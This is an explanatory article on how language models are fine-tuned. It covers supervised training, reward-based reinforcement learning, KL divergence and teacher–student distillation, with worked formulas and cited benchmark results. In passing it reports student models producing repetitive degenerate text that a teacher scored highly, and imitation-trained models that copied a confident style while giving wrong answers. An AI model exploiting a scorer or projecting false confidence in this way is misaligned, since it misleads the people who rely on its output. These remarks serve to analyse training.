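# Teacher–student training and reward design in fine-tuning language models

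## What do a teacher and a reward each supply in fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model after pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict general text. A pretrained model has broad knowledge but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Fine-tuning builds these habits by adjusting the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, according to a training signal that determines which outputs should become more likely. The signal can come from a teacher, another model whose text or probabilities the model in training (the student) learns to reproduce. It can also come from a reward, a number that some procedure assigns to the model's own output.

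Large developers use both a teacher and a reward, often in sequence. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes on-policy distillation, a hybrid of the two, as a third major component of fine-tuning alongside supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The paper lists DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and GLM-5 among the models whose makers rely on this method.

### Two updates to the same probabilities

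A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. After "The capital of Australia is", a model might give 0.8 to "Canberra" and 0.15 to "Sydney", and spread the remaining 0.05 over some 100,000 other tokens. To produce text, software draws one token from these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product of next-token probabilities:

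$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. The letter $\pi$ stands for "policy", the reinforcement learning term for a rule that gives each possible action a probability. In *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat the prompt plus the tokens so far as the state, and the next token as the action. A rollout is one complete response the policy produces during training.

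Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) starts from example responses that already exist, whether a person or a teacher model wrote them. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which for one example is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

An example token to which the model gave probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to this sum, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6, so training pushes hardest on the tokens the model considered least likely. The sum includes every token, and the formula is the same whether a token decided the answer or was one of several harmless ways to begin a sentence.

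In reinforcement learning the model writes first and the score comes afterwards. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, boils the policy-gradient update down to one line:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The gradient on the right is the direction to move the weights to make the sampled token more likely. The multiplier $A_t$ is the advantage, which is how much better the response scored than a baseline. The simplest baseline is the average reward over a batch. The update raises the log-probability of whatever the model sampled in proportion to its advantage. Suppose a right answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and a quarter of the batch is right. A right answer then has an advantage of 0.75, so its tokens become more likely, while a wrong one has an advantage of −0.25, so its tokens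 become less likely. Subtracting the baseline removes much of the update's noise without changing its average direction. Every token in a response gets the same advantage unless the developer also trains a second network to estimate how promising each partial response is.

SFT is the second formula with the advantage set to 1 and the text fixed in advance. The two updates differ only in where the text comes from and what number multiplies each token's term.

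### KL divergence, in two directions

A teacher can offer more than text. Anyone who can read its next-token probabilities can measure how far the student's lie from them, and the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, an average of the log-ratio between two distributions. Its value depends on which distribution does the averaging. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) gives the standard pair of definitions. Forward KL averages over the teacher $T$, reverse KL over the student $S$:

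$$\text{forward: } \sum_v T(v)\log\frac{T(v)}{S(v)} \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } \sum_v S(v)\log\frac{S(v)}{T(v)}$$

Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the student and teacher agree exactly and positive otherwise. Forward KL heavily penalises the student for assigning low probability to a token that is likely under the teacher, while reverse KL heavily penalises it for assigning high probability to a token that is unlikely under the teacher.

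In an example with a vocabulary of three tokens, the teacher assigns equally high probability to the first two and low probability to the third. Student A puts nearly all its probability on the first token, while student B gives all three equal probability.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | | |
| Student A | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 1.58 |
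| Student B | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.32 |

Student A matches the teacher more closely by reverse KL, while student B matches it much more closely by forward KL. In each case, the worse student's higher divergence comes mainly from one token. Student A gives token 2 almost no probability, which adds 0.49 × log(0.49/0.01), or 1.91 using natural logarithms, to its forward KL. The other two tokens reduce the total only to 1.58. Student B gives a third of its probability to the poor token, which adds 0.94 to its reverse KL.

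Forward KL is therefore usually called "mode-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking", where a mode is a peak of the distribution. Agarwal and colleagues (2023) illustrated the difference in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* by fitting a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks. The curve settled on one peak under reverse KL, but kept some probability wherever the target had some under forward KL. Song and Zheng (2026) conclude in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that when a small student spreads its probability to cover everything, some falls between the good answers, where there may be only nonsense, and that one coherent answer is better than a blend of several.

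The difference is somewhat smaller than the labels suggest. Song and Zheng themselves cite work showing that the labels do not strictly hold for the discrete distributions of language models, and in the example above reverse KL separates the students by only 0.05. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) explains that when the teacher's distribution is nearly flat, the mode-seeking tendency disappears and reverse KL can leave the student more spread out than the teacher. This should happen in some contexts, though the paper's language-model experiments showed no such spreading on average.

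A sturdier difference lies in how hard each direction pushes. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) derives the gradient for each token's logit, the raw score that the model turns into a probability. For forward KL it is just the student's probability minus the teacher's. For reverse KL it is

$$S(v)\left[\log\frac{S(v)}{T(v)} - \mathrm{KL}(S \,\|\, T)\right]$$

with the student's own probability as a factor in front. Put student A's neglected second token into both. The forward push has a size of 0.48 and the reverse push 0.045, about a tenth as much, so a student that has nearly lost a good token gets little help from reverse KL in recovering it.

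SFT on text sampled from a teacher minimises forward KL on average, because forward KL is an average over the teacher's outputs. Reverse KL needs samples from the student, which reinforcement learning already produces.

### Who writes the text, and how dense the scores are

Most of the methods in this field differ first in who writes the training text. Training is off-policy when the text comes from elsewhere (a person, a teacher, an older version of the model) and on-policy when the current model has just written it. They differ next in how densely the scores fall, whether on every token or once per response. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 report from an AI company, arranges the main methods by these two choices:

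| Method | Who writes the text | How dense the scores are |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Someone else (off-policy) | Every token |
| Reinforcement learning | The model itself (on-policy) | Usually once per response |
| On-policy distillation | The model itself (on-policy) | Every token, from the teacher's probabilities |

In the fourth combination, a developer can train on stored pairs of responses, each with a single judgment of which response is better. Zhao and colleagues classify the common form of this method as off-policy.

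Thinking Machines explains the trade-off through chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach, where the positions come from your own play but the only feedback is the result. SFT on a teacher's text is like watching a grandmaster play excellent moves in positions a novice will seldom reach. This mismatch matters for language models because each token becomes part of the input for the next. A student that makes an early mistake its teacher never makes has to continue from text unlike anything in its training, and is then more likely to make another. On-policy distillation is like having a coach grade every move of the novice's own game.

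How much it matters whether the teacher or the student writes the training text depends heavily on the pair of models. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compared training on a teacher's rollouts with training on the student's own rollouts, with the same teacher grading both. Training on the student's rollouts worked better in every pairing, by under 1 point where teacher and student shared a base model and by 28.4 points in the most lopsided pairing of a weak teacher with a strong student.

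Who writes the training text also seems to affect how much of the model changes. In a matched comparison on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Yu and colleagues found that on-policy distillation moved the weights by 0.05% of their overall size and left 83% of them visibly unchanged, while SFT moved them by 0.83% and left only 27% unchanged. Both methods score every token, so the density of feedback cannot explain the gap. The reinforcement-learning run that produced the teacher was similar to distillation, moving the weights by 0.07% and leaving 78% unchanged. But another reinforcement-learning run in the same study changed about two-thirds of the weights.

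### How much one response can teach

A right-or-wrong reward answers one yes-or-no question per response, whether the response is ten tokens long or a hundred thousand. It can carry at most one bit, and usually carries less. *bits per sample*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's blog, works out how much less. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the verdict carries on average

$$-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

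bits. That is one full bit when the model succeeds half the time, 0.08 bits when it succeeds once in a hundred attempts, and nothing if it always fails. Showing the model the right answer instead supplies $-\log_2 p$ bits, or 6.6 at a success rate of one in a hundred. Demonstrations therefore teach most where the model is weakest, and there a reward teaches next to nothing.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* gives an upper bound on how much information about the reward a policy-gradient update can contain. The update multiplies the gradient of the rollout's log-probability by the advantage. The gradient depends only on the policy and the text, so all the update's information about the reward comes from the advantage, a single number, and cannot exceed that number's entropy. One of the company's training runs used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, so at one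 bit per attempt the reward supplied at most 320,000 bits. By the company's rule of thumb, ordinary training text holds about one bit per token, so 320 demonstrations of 1,000 tokens each would hold about the same amount. The bound applies to policy gradients but may not apply to other reinforcement learning methods. A method that also learned to predict its environment could extract more from each episode.

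A single verdict also fails to say where the trouble lay. Song and Zheng give the case of a 1,000-token proof that goes wrong at step 999: the 998 sound steps take the same penalty as the mistake. A teacher that grades the student's text returns a number at every position, so the amount of feedback grows with the length of the response, and each number points at a place. Thinking Machines tested what that is worth. Its researchers trained a model by reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the starting model. The copy reached the teacher's level in under 10 steps. (The comparison flatters distillation in one respect, since somebody had to run the 70 steps before there was a teacher to learn from.)

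Counting tokens overstates the teacher's advantage, however, because its grades are partly redundant. In *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation*, Yao, Dou and Liu (2026) took 64 fixed rollouts on a single mathematics problem and had the teacher grade only the first 128 tokens of each, then the first 512, and up to 7,168. Grading beyond about 1,024 tokens barely raised the student's test accuracy, even though the student could learn from the later tokens. Training on any one block of 1,024 tokens closed about 92% of the gap between student and teacher on that block. It also closed 46% to 70% of the gap on blocks left out of training, so the student had already learned much of what the later grades could teach.

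A reward supplies only a few bits per response, but they are all about the task. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) argue that a demonstration mixes useful structure with incidental wording and gives the model no way to tell them apart, whereas over many rollouts the features that earn reward accumulate and the rest cancel out. To test this, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with only 13 trainable parameters. It reached 91% on grade-school mathematics problems through reinforcement learning and 83% through SFT. The paper gives two different scores for the untrained model, 76% and 88%, so the gap between the methods is safer to rely on than the gain from either. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay that describes itself as speculative, adds that SFT on a model's own successful rollouts does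 worse than policy gradients, even though SFT gets a signal from every token and should do much better if only the number of bits per response mattered.

### Two stand-ins for one aim

A bit count measures how quickly a signal can specify a behaviour, not whether anyone wanted that behaviour. A reward for correct final answers also reinforces lucky guesses. A teacher's probabilities rate text, including text with errors, by how likely the teacher would be to write it. Thinking Machines calls reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always means behaviour that the teacher favours, but the teacher may favour behaviour that the designer doesn't want. The company also describes its method as using the teacher as a reward model, and a model trained by reward can in turn teach others. Either way, the designer optimises a substitute for what they want and has to worry about where the substitute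 differs from the goal.

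## How does a student learn from text its teacher wrote?

Distillation began as a way to make models that need less computation to run. In 2006 Rich Caruana and two collaborators trained one small model to reproduce the outputs of a large collection of models, and it learned much of what the collection had learned. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, generalised the method and named it distillation. Their networks classified images of digits or segments of speech. The method also applies to language models because they pick each next token from a fixed list.

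### Soft targets and temperature

An ordinary training label gives only the right class. A trained teacher network also assigns a probability to every wrong class, and these probabilities contain much of what it has learned. For example, it may give a picture of a BMW a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but a many times smaller one of being a carrot. A student trained on the full set of probabilities, which Hinton and colleagues called soft targets, learns which classes resemble each other as well as which one is right.

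The trouble is that a good teacher is nearly always sure. One handwritten 2 might get a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, and another 2 the reverse. The difference shows which 2s look like 3s, but numbers so close to zero barely affect the cross-entropy loss. Hinton and colleagues therefore divided each class's logit $z_i$ by a temperature $T$ before turning the logits into probabilities:

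$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

A temperature of 1 gives the usual probabilities. A higher one flattens them, because it turns the ratio between any two probabilities into its $T$-th root. At a temperature of 20, the 3 in the first example goes from a millionth as likely as the 2 to half as likely, and the 7 from a billionth to just over a third. The student trains against the softened targets at the same temperature, then runs at a temperature of 1. (Softening also shrinks the gradients by a factor of $T^2$, so anyone who mixes soft targets with ordinary labels has to multiply the soft part by $T^2$ to keep the balance.)

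In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller network trained only on labels made 146. The smaller network made 74 errors when it was also trained to match the large network's soft targets. It learned to recognize threes even when researchers removed every 3 from its training images. It missed 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test, but only 14 after they raised a single number, its bias toward answering "3".

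Soft targets also reduced the amount of data a student needed. In a speech-recognition experiment, a student trained on 3% of the recordings reached 57.0% accuracy with soft targets and 44.5% with labels. A model trained on all the recordings reached 58.9%. The teacher had also been trained on the full set, though, so its probabilities gave the student some information from the other 97%.

### From probabilities to text

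Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, brought the method to machine translation. They first had the student match the teacher's probabilities word by word along a human translation. But a translation is a chain of choices, and one wrong word can spoil the rest, so they also wanted the student to match the teacher's distribution over whole sentences:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{seq}} = -\sum_{y} q(y \mid x)\,\log p(y \mid x)$$

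Here $x$ is the source sentence, $q$ is the teacher's probability for a translation $y$, and $p$ is the student's. The sum runs over every possible translation, so nobody can compute it. Kim and Rush kept only the term for the teacher's top translation from beam search, which extends several promising partial sentences at once. The method is then to train a teacher, have it translate the training set, and train the student on those translations with the ordinary loss.

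In English-to-German translation, a student with 84 million parameters scored 14.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, when it learned from human text. Word-level distillation raised its score to 15.4, and sequence-level distillation raised it to 18.9. The teacher, with 221 million parameters, scored only 17.7 when it chose the most likely word at each step, as the student did, and 19.5 with beam search.

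Kim and Rush's explanation is that the student stopped using its limited capacity to model every possible translation of a sentence. On average, the student gave its most probable translation 16.9% of the probability, up from 0.9%. Its own translations improved, but it became much worse at predicting the human ones. Beam-search text, unlike text sampled at random, therefore pushes the student toward the teacher's most probable outputs, so training on a teacher's text is not always mode-covering.

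Unlike learning from probabilities, learning from text doesn't require access to the teacher's internals, which is useful because most commercial models offer only text. It also works when the teacher and student divide words into tokens differently.

### The recipe for reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out long reasoning before it answers, and this reasoning is now the most valuable part of the teacher's text. The developer collects prompts, samples one or more solutions to each from the teacher, discards those with wrong final answers, and fine-tunes the student on the reasoning and answers that remain.

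The best-known example is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek that describes a large reasoning model, R1, and six smaller models trained on its text. The training set had about 600,000 reasoning examples and about 200,000 others covering writing, factual questions, translation and other general tasks. For the reasoning examples, DeepSeek sampled several responses to each prompt from an intermediate version of R1 and kept only the correct ones, checking them with fixed rules where possible and otherwise with its earlier model DeepSeek-V3. It also discarded reasoning that mixed languages or was hard to read. Examples across the whole set averaged 5,355 tokens, for a total of about 4.3 billion.

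DeepSeek then fine-tuned open Qwen and Llama models on this data, without reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved on its first attempt in AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming).

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
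| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama 70B, distilled | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The second-last row shows the result of training the 32-billion-parameter model without a teacher. DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning on it for more than 10,000 steps, using mathematics, code and science problems, and it scored 25.6 points lower on AIME than the distilled version of the same model. This gap is what one would expect if demonstrations help a model most where it is weakest.

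This was one run on one base model, and the comparison leaves out the resources used to make R1, the teacher. DeepSeek concluded that going further would still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. It also expected that reinforcement learning would substantially improve the distilled models. Fine-tuning on teacher text now often serves as a warm-up for other methods.

### Which data, and which teacher

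For *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments to learn which parts of the recipe matter. For each variant they generated 31,600 examples, fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on them, and averaged its scores on eight tests of mathematics, code and science.

The choice of questions had the clearest effect. The best source of programming questions beat the worst by 17.2 points on average. Adding more sources for variety lowered the score, from 41.3 with the two best code sources to 36.4 with the sixteen best. Picking questions that another model rated as hard or answered at length helped. Whether people or models had written the questions made no consistent difference.

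With the size of the dataset fixed, students learned about as much from sixteen teacher answers to each of a few questions as from one answer to each of many. A developer short of good questions can therefore get at least sixteen times as much data from them by having the teacher answer each one repeatedly.

Surprisingly, filtering the teacher's answers did not clearly help. Guha and colleagues generated twice as many answers as they needed and tried several ways to choose the better half. On mathematics tests, students scored 61.4 when trained on answers GPT had verified and 64.8 when trained on randomly chosen ones. A few filters did better for code and science, but none clearly beat keeping all the data.

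This suggests that a wrong final answer spoils much less of a long solution than one might expect. A correctness filter may also do some harm, because it mostly removes hard questions, which taught the most. DeepSeek's filter may still have been useful, since the two teams used different data and DeepSeek also filtered for readability.

QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model from Alibaba, produced better students than DeepSeek-R1, even though R1 beats it by 8 points on GPQA Diamond and 23 on JEEBench, a set of questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Students of QwQ averaged 44.2 with either code or mathematics data, while students of R1 averaged 42.3 with code and 41.6 with mathematics. Students of a third teacher, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, averaged around 30, so the choice of teacher can matter far more than the gap between QwQ and R1 suggests. Nobody has a reliable way to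 choose the best teacher in advance. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) calls teacher selection an open problem and notes that a given student may be unable to build on the intermediate steps of a correct solution.

Guha and colleagues trained OpenThinker3-7B by fine-tuning alone, on 1.2 million examples with QwQ as the teacher. It scored 53% on AIME 2025, 15 points above DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. Gains from further data come slowly. Thinking Machines trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 400,000 prompts from the same dataset and reached 60% on AIME 2024. Scores were rising with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so the company estimated that reaching 70% would take about 2 million. On-policy distillation reached 70% with a fraction of the compute.

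### Does the student learn the skill or the style?

Two years before these results, learning from a teacher's text looked much less promising. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

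On benchmarks of general knowledge, factual recall and programming, however, the students did no better than the models they had started from, and sometimes did worse, no matter how much ChatGPT text they trained on. They had learned to sound like ChatGPT. When asked how one reinforcement-learning algorithm improves on another, the best student gave an answer laid out like ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but its content was completely wrong. Raters without the expertise or time to check would easily miss the errors.

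In the same study, about 6,000 synthetic question-and-answer pairs in the style of one factual test brought a student close to ChatGPT's accuracy on that test. A larger base model also raised scores where more imitation data did not. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that most of ChatGPT's advantage came from its stronger base model, and that a small amount of fine-tuning data could not make up the difference.

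Reasoning distillation has overturned the pessimistic half of this conclusion. Students have gained tens of points when graded by answer keys and test suites, where a confident tone doesn't raise the score. But the newer work resembles the cases in which imitation succeeded in 2023. Its data concentrates on mathematics and code, and its students start from much stronger base models. DeepSeek also used nearly 30 times as many tokens as the largest run in the 2023 study. The teacher's text is different too, because it includes working that the student can reuse on new problems, whereas a typical ChatGPT reply gave mainly conclusions. All of these changed together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

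Factual knowledge still seems to transfer poorly. DeepSeek's smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on competition mathematics but 16 points lower on GPQA Diamond, which depends more on scientific knowledge. OpenThinker3-7B scored 45 points higher than its starting model on AIME 2025 and more than twice as high on GPQA, but its score fell from 12.7% to 10.2% on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. Longer reasoning can probably help a small model use the facts it already has, but it can't teach the model new ones.

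### Exposure bias

Even with good data, a student that learns only from its teacher's text gets no practice in continuing from its own mistakes. This problem is usually called exposure bias. According to *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026), researchers in imitation learning, which trains robots and other agents to copy an expert, were working on it by 2011.

That work also produced a bound on how errors accumulate, which Song and Zheng apply to language models. If the student departs from the teacher on a fraction $\epsilon$ of tokens in the teacher's text, the expected number of departures over $T$ tokens of its own text can grow as fast as $\epsilon T^2$.

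The square comes from the worst case, in which one mistake makes every later token wrong. A student that errs once in 10,000 tokens would average 0.1 errors in a 1,000-token response if its errors stayed isolated. In the worst case, it would average 48 errors in that response and 187 in one twice as long.

Real students do far better than this. DeepSeek's distilled models trained on solutions thousands of tokens long, and they could hardly solve competition mathematics problems if every mistake led to a wrong answer. The text from their teacher, R1, probably helps, because it often shows R1 rechecking its work and abandoning a failed approach. The students therefore see many examples of recovery, though only from R1's mistakes.

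It is hard to measure how much a student's errors accumulate as it writes. In *Backtracking When It Strays*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) took a 4-billion-parameter student that had already learned from a teacher's text and compared its next-token predictions after its own writing with those after the teacher's. The two sets of predictions moved further apart as the text grew longer, which is consistent with accumulating error. But any two solutions to a problem tend to diverge as they go on, even when both are right, so accumulated error cannot explain all of the widening.

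*DistillLens* (2026) uses a metric from earlier work that comes closer to isolating the extra error that arises when the student continues from its own text. The metric adds up the student's divergence from the teacher along text the student wrote, then subtracts the divergence expected over the same length of teacher-written text. It still assumes that the teacher's predictions are a sound standard after text the teacher would never have written.

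Wang and colleagues found more direct evidence that a student benefits from practice with its own mistakes. They let the student write until its steps became too unlikely under the teacher, went back to the last sound step, and had the teacher continue from there. They then trained the student on text that included its mistake followed by the teacher's correction. This improved average performance on reasoning tasks by roughly 3%.

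### When a model learns from its own samples

Exposure bias ought to disappear when student and teacher are the same model. Thinking Machines tested this by sampling responses from Qwen3-32B to the prompts of Tulu 3, a public dataset for chat and instruction-following, and then fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on its own responses. On average such training should change nothing. The expected gradient is zero, because the probabilities of all possible responses always sum to 1:

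$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;=\; \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;=\; 0$$

In practice, the model got worse at following instructions at any learning rate large enough to be useful. Gradually lowering the rate could stop the decline but did not restore the lost performance.

The company suggests the reason is that the average hides what happens in each batch. A finite batch never matches the model's distribution exactly, so it pushes the weights slightly in some arbitrary direction. The model then differs slightly from the one that wrote the data, so the remaining samples are off-policy, and the errors compound as they would with any other teacher's text.

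Thinking Machines offers this only as a possible explanation. The random pushes could do the same damage without errors compounding over long responses, and the experiment doesn't separate the two possibilities. A model's own text still seems safer than another model's. When the company trained the smaller Qwen3-8B on internal documents, it mixed in chat examples to preserve the model's conversational ability. Examples written by Qwen3-8B worked better than examples written by Qwen3-32B.

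## How does a teacher grade text its student wrote?

In on-policy distillation, a small student writes the training text and a large teacher grades it, so the student practices continuing from its own mistakes. The teacher only has to grade, which is much faster than writing. A model must run once for every token it writes, but it can grade a finished response in a single run, which gives its probability for every token.

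### The algorithm

In the version that Thinking Machines published, each training step goes as follows:

1. The student writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the software records the log-probability the student gave to each token it chose.
2. The teacher runs once over each response, which gives its own log-probability for the same tokens.
3. The software sets each token's advantage to the teacher's log-probability minus the student's.
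4. A policy-gradient update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely.

In symbols, the advantage of token $y_t$ is

$$A_t = \log\frac{\pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ the student. Suppose the student gave a token probability 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.05. The advantage is log(0.05/0.5), or −2.30, and the token becomes less likely. If the student gave another token 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the advantage is +1.10 and the token becomes more likely. Where the two agree, the advantage is zero.

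The method needs no answer key or reward model. The student doesn't have to finish its response either, because the teacher can grade each token using only the text up to that point. Developers who already run reinforcement learning can adopt the method by changing about one line of code. Their programs often include a KL penalty that keeps the model close to its starting version, and replacing the starting version with the teacher turns that penalty into distillation.

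Thinking Machines shows the grades for a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the right answer is zero because they melt. A 4-billion-parameter student treated it as plain arithmetic. The teacher, a 235-billion-parameter model that answers correctly, most heavily penalized the tokens that began the misleading phrases. The wrong final answer got no penalty, because after that reasoning the teacher expected it too. So the grades can show where a solution went wrong, but they don't measure whether a statement is true.

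### From whole responses to single tokens

The advantage formula comes from the reverse KL between the two models' distributions over whole responses. A response's probability is a product of next-token probabilities, so the log-ratio of two such products is a sum:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_T(y \mid x)}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[-\sum_t A_t\right]$$

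Making the advantages add up to more is therefore the same as bringing the student closer to the teacher. Each term in the sum depends on which token the student happened to draw. Averaging over all the tokens it could have drawn gives the reverse KL at that position, so the whole splits exactly into per-token pieces, as Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, write it:

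$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

The usual update, however, is not the exact gradient of this quantity. A change to one token also changes what the student is likely to write afterwards. Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *MiniLLM*, derived the full gradient, in which each token's multiplier is (apart from a constant that averages out) its own advantage plus those of all later tokens:

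$$R_t = \sum_{t' \ge t} A_{t'}$$

The full gradient and the usual update can push the same token in opposite directions. Suppose the good token from the example above comes right before the bad one, which ends the response. The full gradient gives the good token 1.10 − 2.30 = −1.20 and makes it less likely, because the student went wrong right after it. The usual update gives it +1.10 and makes it more likely. The usual update teaches the student what to write next given the text so far, but doesn't teach it to avoid writing text that it continues badly.

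Thinking Machines acknowledges that counting later tokens is more mathematically correct, but found that it did not improve results. This may be because, in a response of several thousand tokens, an early token's multiplier would include the random variation from every token after it.

Gu and colleagues kept the later terms, which required several fixes. They computed the immediate term exactly over the whole vocabulary to reduce noise. They averaged the later terms instead of summing them, because the sum favoured short responses and drove the student towards empty ones. Their students, especially the small ones, sometimes produced degenerate text, such as repeated phrases, that the teacher scored highly. To suppress it, Gu and colleagues drew each token from a mixture of the two models' probabilities, weighted 80% to the student and 20% to the teacher.

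### Origins in imitation learning

The idea of grading a learner on its own attempts predates language models. DAgger, a 2011 imitation learning algorithm, lets the learner act, asks an expert what it would have done in each situation the learner reached, adds those answers to the training data, retrains and repeats. Song and Zheng explain that this improves the worst case for accumulated errors from $\epsilon T^2$ to $\epsilon T$, so errors grow only in proportion to length. They doubt that the guarantee fully carries over to language models, because DAgger assumes an expert who knows the right action in any situation, while a teacher model that has to continue a badly derailed text may give unreliable probabilities.

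*MiniLLM* and *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* both appeared in June 2023 and brought student-written text into the distillation of language models. The second paper calls its method generalized knowledge distillation (GKD) and credits DAgger-style methods. GKD has two settings: the fraction of training text that the student writes and the divergence used to compare the two models. When the fraction is zero and the divergence is forward KL, GKD reduces to ordinary distillation. Like the later methods, it treats the sampled text as fixed when computing the gradient, which keeps training stable and limits the compute it needs.

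The experiments used T5, a family of Google models, with a teacher of about 3 billion parameters and students of 77 to 800 million that had already gone through SFT. Averaged over student sizes, training on the student's own text improved students 2.1 times as much as older distillation methods on summarisation, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic problems. The summarisation and arithmetic runs used forward KL, so training on student-written text does not require reverse KL.

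### How many tokens to grade at each position

The log-ratio of one sampled token is a noisy estimate of the KL at that position, though it is correct on average. Returning more of the teacher's probabilities at each position reduces the noise but takes more memory. The table shows how many probabilities are returned for one response of 7,000 tokens with a vocabulary of 100,000.

| Version | Teacher probabilities per position | Per response |
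|---|---|---|
| Sampled token | 1 | 7,000 |
| Top-k, with k = 16 | 16 | 112,000 |
| Full vocabulary | 100,000 | 700 million |

Li and colleagues compared the sampled-token version with top-k, using the student's 1, 4, 16 or 64 most likely tokens. The student was DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the teacher was the same model after further reinforcement learning. The sampled-token version did about as well as top-k on average across three mathematics tests. Using more than 4 tokens added almost nothing to accuracy, though training ran more smoothly with 16 or 64. Only top-1 was clearly worse, with sudden jumps in the student's entropy and update size.

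Top-1 and the sampled-token version both grade one token per position, so the number of tokens can't explain the failure. The sampled token varies from one rollout to the next in proportion to the student's own probabilities, and over time the grades cover everything the student is likely to write. Top-1 always grades the favourite. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny update can change which one that is, and the signal jumps with it. (The paper's formula rescales the listed probabilities to add up to 1, which for a single token would leave no signal at all, so the top-1 run presumably used something slightly different.)

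Rescaling can also make the divergence misleading for longer lists. Suppose the student gives its two most likely tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, while the teacher gives them 0.06 and 0.03. After rescaling, both models' probabilities are two thirds and one third, so the measured divergence is zero even though the teacher puts 91% of its probability on other tokens. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) avoids this by grouping all the other tokens into one bucket, which raises the divergence in this example to 1.85. The paper reports almost no extra memory use and no significant loss of performance. *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses the same bucket and also finds diminishing returns beyond a moderate number of tokens.

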